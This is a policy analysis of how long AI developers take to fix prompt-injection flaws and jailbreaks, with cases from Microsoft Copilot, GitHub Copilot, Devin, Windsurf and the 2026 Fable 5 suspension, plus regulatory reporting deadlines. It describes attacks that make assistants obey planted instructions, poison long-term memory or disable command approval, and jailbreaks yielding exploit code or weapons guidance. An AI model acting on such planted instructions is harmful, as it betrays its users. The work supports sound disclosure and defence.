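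Aim Security, a start-up, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot in January 2025. Microsoft took five months to fix it. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said this was on the "(very) high side" in an interview with Goldman (2025) for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Aim did not publish until Microsoft had finished. Customers did not have to install anything.

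A deadline might have shortened the search for the right teams, but it would have helped less with the failed first fix. That fix came roughly 90 days after the report, so if a 90-day deadline had defined a fix loosely, Microsoft might have met it while the flaw was still open.

The security company Varonis found three more flaws in Microsoft's assistants. In each, when a victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, the assistant carried out an attacker's instructions. Red Hot Cyber dates the report of the first, Reprompt, to 31 August 2025 and the fix to 13 January 2026, 135 days later. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) confirms that Microsoft patched it. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned another of the flaws, SearchLeak, an identifier on 4 June 2026 and rated it "critical", its highest severity rating.

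The slowest fix was for CoSnitch. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches about eight months later, in August 2026 (Varonis, *CoSnitch*, 2026). Fame Systems mentions a quiet partial fix in February, but Varonis does not. Varonis saw no evidence of attacks.

Reprompt and CoSnitch affected the same product, and both attacks began with a prompt carried in a link. Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it fixed Reprompt. At least one of the two flaws was open for almost a year, measured from the first report to the last fix, although a catalogue would list them separately, with a shorter delay for each.

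CoSnitch also let a web page plant instructions in the assistant's long-term memory, which stayed there until the user deleted them, even after a password change. A patch that only blocked new attacks would leave earlier victims compromised, so the deadline for this kind of flaw should also cover searching for planted instructions, much as CISA requires forensic triage for the worst software flaws.

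Microsoft was quicker with GitHub Copilot. Hidden instructions in a file could make this assistant turn off its requirement to ask the user before running commands. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025 and describes Microsoft's response in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft reproduced the problem, told him a few weeks later that it had already been tracking it, and released a fix on 12 August. The fix came 44 days after his report, but Microsoft had known about the flaw for longer. At least one other researcher reported the same flaw, and a third seems to have found it too, so attackers could also have found it on their own.

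The August fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that tracks discussion of the flaw, reproduces a November 2025 social media post whose author says that he bypassed the fix and that Microsoft then released another under a new identifier. One post is weak evidence, but Rehberger had also noticed other settings files that the assistant could change with similar results. Testing the August fix against close variants of the attack might have caught the problem.

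That same summer, the security company Tenable tried to report a different prompt injection in GitHub Copilot Chat. It asked GitHub for a contact on 9 and 15 July. GitHub replied that reports had to go through the HackerOne platform, which Tenable said it could not use. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor concluded that users could prevent the attack with an existing feature for marking projects as trusted. It did not consider the flaw a security issue and will not release a fix.

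Some companies didn't answer researchers' reports or follow-up questions. Cognition, which makes Devin, acknowledged a report from Rehberger within days but ignored his questions about a fix, according to Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*. He published after about four months. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes an attack on Windsurf that could send a user's secret keys to an outsider, even with automatic execution turned off. HiddenLayer emailed the company, followed up two weeks later, and published after 77 days without a reply. In the meantime, Rehberger published four posts about Windsurf, listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, so the company had other warnings.

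Those four were among 29 posts on AI products that Rehberger published in August 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reviewed the first half of the series in *The Summer of Johann*. He found that companies had fixed some of the flaws but had left an "alarming number" open after 90 or 120 days. He thought most of these were in tools that would become much less useful if the company fixed the flaw. More time would not help such a company much, because it has to decide whether to give up the feature. A deadline would force it to make that decision.

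A finder can also lose time convincing a company that a flaw exists. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) says he told OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' private data, and that OpenAI reopened his reports before accepting them. OpenAI then gave the flaw the top priority rating and paid him $2,000, and the bounty site Bugcrowd lists it as fixed. He refers to a "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem", presumably because a real leak can look like data the model made up. This is the finder's account. But if a deadline started only when a company accepted a report, time the company spent wrongly rejecting it would not count toward the deadline.

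A company that pays for a report may still not tell its customers about the flaw. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for finding prompt injections in their AI agents, but the companies then kept quiet about the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Deployers who don't hear about a flaw have no reason to check whether anyone used it before the fix.

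### Jailbreaks

The fastest fix with reasonably clear dates is the one for Fable 5. The government's order came on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic had a new classifier in place by the time the controls ended 18 days later. The conditions were unusual because Anthropic's best models were switched off, which gave it a strong commercial reason to hurry. But it also spent those days reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the classifier itself may have taken much less time.

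The fix also had more outside scrutiny than most. Anthropic writes that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Amazon had got past the old ones, so CAISI's praise does not confirm that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique. The figure of over 99% is Anthropic's own.

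In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included partly redacted screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. The company, now called SpaceXAI, may have blocked the technique without telling him. Its safeguards were still weak in July 2026, when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5.

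CERT/CC's note on the two techniques it published in April 2025 gives no dates for the individual developers' fixes.

Sometimes the developer denies there is anything to fix. Soon after the launch of Fable 5, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. If the developer alone decides such disputes, it also decides whether a deadline starts.

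### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Even FAR.AI gets no guarantee that a developer will act on a finding, and the developer alone sets the timetable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have sometimes had to contact people they knew on the right teams to get attention, and most researchers have no such contacts.

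Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company consents. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed either agreement may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

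Secrecy before a fix is reasonable, since a published jailbreak for weapons questions could do serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to secrecy that continues after the fix. Secrecy also prevents anyone from compiling a better table than the one above, because the people who know when a developer received a report and when it fixed the problem can't publish the dates.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, run through HackerOne, has looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made it more open because of government pressure over Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than those for weapons.

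Google says it does not run a similar programme because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the reporting tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not follow up. They could also file a legal complaint, though Google warned on the form that it might take no action. Neither tool let them describe the technique that had produced an answer.

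They also reject Google's reason, because developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments with retrained classifiers support them for a single technique. Google has a better case if it means making a model resistant to jailbreaks in general, but a deadline for blocking one exploited technique would not require that.

Fear of lawsuits may be another reason developers don't answer reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that never answers a report leaves less of a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible explanation but have no direct evidence that it accounts for xAI's behaviour. They are also campaigning for a new reporting system, so their account presents one side.

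### What developers promise

Developers' published terms promise different things, and most of them don't include a date for a fix.

| Developer | Published term | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Begin preliminary mitigations at once for the most severe jailbreaks | The start of a fix, with no date for finishing |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A team to monitor key reporting channels round the clock | Attention to reports, with no time limit for a reply |
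| Anthropic, June 2026 | Quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks | Disclosure, to the government only |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Finders may publish once they have agreed a date | Disclosure to the public |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "Appropriate corrective action" within 30 days if its safety argument weakens | Action within a set time, but not necessarily a fix |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, weapons bounties | Rewards for accepted reports | Payment, in return for secrecy |
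| Google, legal complaint form | No guarantee of action | Nothing |

Anthropic's pledge to begin mitigations at once is the closest thing to a deadline for jailbreaks that are already being exploited. Anthropic's example of a jailbreak in the most severe class is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Nearly all the misuse in its threat reports was far less serious. The pledge also takes effect only after someone has confirmed the severity, and Anthropic doesn't say how long that may take.

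The 30-day term is in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's safeguards against weapons-related misuse were adequate. Anthropic promised to watch for changes that could weaken this argument, such as universal jailbreaks becoming publicly available. If it found one that mattered, a senior official would investigate and act within 30 days. That official would decide what action was appropriate.

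The report also estimates that Anthropic could often adjust its classifiers in one to 10 days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might need new defences that take weeks or months to build. Anthropic gave these figures to describe its options and did not commit to them. If the estimates are right, Anthropic could usually meet CISA's 14-day deadline with a classifier update but would sometimes miss the three-day one. It could meet neither deadline if it had to build a new kind of defence.

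Training is the quickest part of the response. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system, split them by date, and trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half, as Peng and colleagues had done. After this training, attacks from the later half succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though deploying it could add days.

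The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought more harmless training examples would probably correct this. A developer working to a very short deadline might have to release the classifier first and add the examples later.

### How long a jailbreak stays usable

For the public, the important measure is how much of the time a working jailbreak is available to anyone who looks for one. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 report that many widely known universal jailbreaks could still get past the refusals of most AI models. It expected such jailbreaks to be available for its own models with the new classifiers on no more than one day in every five to 10, or about 37 to 73 days a year. This forecast covered only questions about weapons.

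If jailbreaks appear one at a time and at regular intervals, the share of time that the public is exposed is:

*days needed for a fix ÷ days between one jailbreak and the next*

Suppose a new universal jailbreak becomes public every 50 days. A developer that takes 10 days to fix each one leaves its model exposed 20% of the time, the upper end of Anthropic's range. With a three-day deadline, the figure would fall to 6%. If the developer took 135 days, as Microsoft did with Reprompt, at least one jailbreak would always work.

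The interval depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find. In Anthropic's public contest with an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak at the time, so someone who earned the top reward after 50 hours would have made $520 an hour. Anthropic hoped the rewards would be enough to make people report jailbreaks instead of selling them, and it paid outside firms to watch black markets for sales.

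Attackers can also use a jailbreak before the developer knows about it. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker could keep one secret for long, because so many other people were searching. But if attackers used a jailbreak for 60 days before anyone reported it, and the developer then took 10 days to fix it, the attackers would have had 70 days to use it. Cutting the fix to three days would reduce the total to 63 days, while finding the jailbreak a month earlier would reduce it to about 40.

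## What governments already require

None of the main US and EU rules on AI sets a deadline for developers to fix a jailbreak. Most of the deadlines they do set are for reports, and most start only after someone has suffered serious harm. In June 2026, though, the US government got a jailbreak fixed in under three weeks by restricting access to a whole model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards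 before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Amazon researchers used a narrow jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write exploit code for one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to the Miami Herald, the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone.

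On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of its case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and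 turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also blamed the company's response to the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack.

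If Anthropic is right, attackers could have got everything in Amazon's report from other models, so suspending Fable 5 kept none of it from them. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a determined attacker might have got more from the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, though the company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion.

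Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said other parts of the department did such assessments, and named CAISI.

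Anthropic reports that CAISI praised both the old safeguards and the new ones, which makes the order harder to understand. If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, it isn't clear that the department's own experts would have agreed there was an emergency. But Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI came to that view.

Officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic block all jailbreaks, which goes well beyond the request Sacks described and is probably impossible for any developer today. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way. Sacks's version of the demand was reasonable in principle, because a developer can often block one technique within days, even if this jailbreak was too minor to justify it.

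Neither side reports an attacker using the jailbreak, so the trigger was a demonstration rather than active exploitation. Acting early can make sense when the possible harm is very large, but the case for urgency then depends heavily on severity, which the two sides disagreed about from the start.

### What it took to lift the controls

The Commerce Department had not published a standard for a fix. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the department to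 publish the steps needed to remove the threat and to say whether other companies' models might face the same restrictions.

Anthropic worked closely with the government on the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly flags more routine coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that in the days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it was worse than at its first release, with tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology.

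The company also made promises that had little to do with Amazon's technique. It offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for government research, and staff to work on the government's priorities. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the decision to lift the controls depended on the classifier. Another developer in the same position would not know whether blocking 90% of attempts would be enough, or whether blocking 99% would be enough without the promises.

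The order may have hindered the fix. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees from a model can exclude some of the researchers needed to repair it.

### Legal objections to the order

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The department has used such notices to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It had never before applied one to the mere use of an AI model (Bloomberg Government, *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*, 2026).

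Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes two main objections. First, the department cited a rule about military intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted nationals of every foreign country. It also did not explain which military intelligence uses it meant. Second, letting someone use a hosted model may not be an export. The user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover.

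The department could reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign company can copy the model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument would probably fail because the department's own rules distinguish potential access to a technology from its release. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal theory at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

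A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. If the courts never settle the question, the department could use the same power in response to another jailbreak, and the next developer would have the same grounds to challenge it.

The department did not put the order through an interagency review. Kessler told the committee that this type of letter did not require one. He also said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the officially voluntary process for releasing new models in the president's June executive order.

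### Deadlines for reports and deadlines for fixes

The other requirements come from legislation and the executive order. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act apply most broadly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest models.

| Rule | Who is bound | What starts the deadline | Report due | Fix due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | In 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No date, but a general duty to reduce risks |
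| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware products sold in the EU | The maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | "Without delay", from 11 December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | In 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
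| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of very large models | The developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred | In 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with companies taking part voluntarily | Nothing | None | None |
| Commerce Department letter of June 2026 | Anthropic | Researchers demonstrated a jailbreak | None | No date, but foreign access had to stop at once |

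### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025 their developers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

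- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The number of days comes from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's parameters, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that hasn't signed still has to report without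 undue delay, but nobody has defined "undue delay" in days.

The Code also calls for the causes of the incident, including any failure or circumvention of the safeguards, so a report would have to mention a jailbreak that contributed to the harm. If a jailbreak has not yet harmed anybody, the developer has no serious incident to report, even if criminals are already using it.

The duty to fix is vaguer. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. Its power is much like the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, but the grounds for using it are written into the law. The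 Commission could demand a safeguard against a single jailbreak, but the Act sets no deadline for delivering it.

These duties also apply to open-weight models that carry systemic risk, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't extend to Article 55. The developer of such a model might have to report an incident caused by a copy it can't repair.

"High-risk" AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, have separate reporting deadlines. The company that built the recruiting assistant might have to report a prompt injection that caused serious harm. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, but it left the reporting duty for general-purpose models in place.

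### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws with both a reporting deadline for exploited vulnerabilities and a duty to fix them. The reporting deadlines took effect on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", normally with a security update.

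The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability much as CISA does. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. The Act's introduction excludes flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing, so a demonstration like Amazon's would not start the deadline.

Whether the Act covers a hosted AI model depends on how the developer supplies it. The Act covers products, such as phone apps and desktop programs, and any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to work. A developer's own chat app can't answer questions without the model on the developer's servers, so the model probably counts as part of the product. A chatbot available only through a website is a service and generally falls outside the Act. The Act could therefore apply to a jailbreak in the app but not to the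 same jailbreak of the same model on the website.

A deployer is in a different position. If the recruiting company sells a desktop program that sends job applications to another company's model, the program is a product, but the model is not remote processing that the recruiting company designed. The company would have to fix the program if it gave the model too much access to the recruiter's mailbox, but could do little about the model itself except limit that access or switch suppliers.

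Even where the Act covers a model, a jailbreak may not meet the definition of exploitation, since the attacker has permission to use the service. Prompt injection fits the definition better, because the attacker acts on the victim's system without the victim's permission. If criminals had used the EchoLeak prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot this autumn, Microsoft would probably have had 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning. After December 2027, a five-month repair like the one in 2025 would be hard to describe as "without delay" unless Microsoft could show that nobody could have done it faster.

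The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, so a manufacturer that takes longer to produce one also gets longer to report in full. The authorities will know about the flaw from the earlier notices, but until the duty to remediate takes effect, they can't say the manufacturer has missed a deadline for fixing it.

### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, though some of the law's other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's parameters, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, a model deceiving its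 developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The last is the most relevant to jailbreaks.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directs a cyberattack himself and uses a jailbroken model as an assistant, the attack doesn't meet that last condition, however much damage it does. This excludes much of the misuse in Anthropic's threat reports. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

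Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to include only those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law. New York's penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for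 later ones, according to BillTrack50.

New York requires a report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and its trigger is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. It could still avoid learning the facts, and neither state's reporting section requires it to keep the logs that would reveal them. Anthropic chose to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says this harms its relations with customers.

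California and New York also let members of the public report incidents. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the authorities will publish only anonymised totals, which will not show how long a named developer took to fix a jailbreak. California's first annual report of these totals is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

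Neither law sets a deadline for fixes, but a developer could create one for itself. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer's framework promised to block a serious jailbreak within 14 days, missing that deadline could break the law, so a careful lawyer would probably advise against making the promise. The developer could later remove it, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

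New York may require more. In May 2026 the senator who sponsored the amendments introduced another bill, also called *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would have the state set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028. Those standards could include a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks.

### The federal clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA and other offices 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the findings, and prioritize fixes and the distribution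 of patches.

The order mentions software vulnerabilities and patches, not jailbreaks, and seems to be aimed at the many flaws that AI models are now finding in ordinary programs. A jailbreak deadline would probably need a body like the clearinghouse, which is meant to confirm flaws and decide which take priority. But companies join voluntarily, and the clearinghouse can't require them to fix anything by a set date. Anthropic has promised to take part, and to share the safeguards it builds against significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them independently, but the order requires neither.

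The order's binding deadlines apply to government offices. For example, it required CISA to issue new directives on protecting civilian agencies, and Directive 26-04 followed eight days later. The order also sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before releasing them to other partners, and states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contrasted this with the letter to Anthropic. The two don't strictly conflict, because the department relied on export law instead of the order, but Anthropic still needed a licence.

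### One jailbreak in criminal use

Suppose a gang jailbreaks a leading hosted model in early 2027 and uses it to write ransomware. The gang locks the computers of a group of German hospitals, which cancel operations for a week and lose €40 million. Several patients become seriously ill because of the delay, but nobody dies, and the hospitals recover their records from backups. The gang is still using the jailbreak on 1 February, when the developer, an American company that has signed the Code of Practice, finds it in its logs and links it to the attack.

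**EU AI Act.** The patients have suffered serious harm to their health, so the developer has 15 days to report, until 16 February. If the disruption to the hospitals also counts as irreversible, the developer has only two days, until 3 February. The backups suggest that it doesn't, though the cancelled operations could support the opposite view. The developer has a general duty to reduce systemic risks, but no deadline for blocking this jailbreak.

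Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer probably doesn't have to file a report if the gang used only the website. If the gang used the developer's desktop app, and a jailbreak counts as an exploited vulnerability, the developer must send a first warning by 2 February and the details by 4 February. The duty to remediate without delay doesn't start until December.

The developer has nothing to report to California or New York, because the losses are far below $1 billion and fewer than 50 people were seriously hurt. Even a much larger attack might not count, because the gang was directing it. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

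Under the executive order, the developer can tell the clearinghouse about any software flaw that the ransomware exploits, and vendors can then patch it. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Neither step stops the jailbreak from working.

**Federal directives and export controls.** CISA can't set a deadline for agencies to fix the jailbreak because it has no CVE identifier. The Commerce Department could try to restrict the model the same day, as it did with Fable 5, and keep the restrictions in place until it was satisfied with the fix. It could also do nothing, since no rule sets a deadline for it to act.

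The developer could therefore send every required report on time and still leave the jailbreak working for weeks. The European Commission might eventually demand better safeguards, but only after opening a case. The hospitals' software suppliers would be under more pressure. If the gang had got in through a listed flaw in an ordinary program, any US agency running that program would have had at most 14 days to fix it.

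## Arguments for and against a mandated deadline

No government has set a general deadline for fixing jailbreaks, and hardly anyone has argued in detail for or against one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closest in their article on disclosure, which lists "an institutional basis for mandatory fix timelines" among the benefits of the reporting system they propose. The two cases below are therefore this analysis's reconstruction, and any argument without a named source is its own.

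### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts only. Researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to warn governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off and the case would count in published statistics.
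- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover both weapons and cyberattacks. Some now last only a month or two.
- Developers should routinely share jailbreak data and countermeasures. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for this among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much they use it.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check the identities of researchers who report jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, and alert all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give developers time to fix the problem before the researcher published. When it ended, the researcher could take public credit and collect a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how long fixes took for each model.

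Barton-Cooper and Gleave's embargo sets a deadline for disclosure rather than for a fix. They don't say how long it should last, though they mention that a few months used to be normal for software. A developer that did nothing would get bad publicity but no fine. Still, the clearinghouse would record when each developer received a report, and its grades would not depend on the developer's opinion. After a year or two, a regulator could use the clearinghouse's figures to choose a realistic deadline instead of copying CISA's.

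Ben Hayum proposes giving a similar job to the government in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other developers' models, judge its severity and decide when to make it public. Government agencies could put more pressure on a developer that ignores reports, but some researchers might not want to report to an intelligence agency. Either arrangement would also create a collection of unfixed flaws, which Longpre and colleagues warn could become a target for attackers.

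### The case for a deadline

The case for a deadline has four premises:

1. Attackers use jailbreaks to do serious harm.
2. Developers can reduce that harm.
3. Left alone, developers act too slowly, because other people bear most of the cost.
4. A deadline would speed them up at an acceptable cost.

The best-documented cases of harm are in Anthropic's threat reports, but the most alarming evidence concerns terrorism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members to jailbreak models so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible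 concern.

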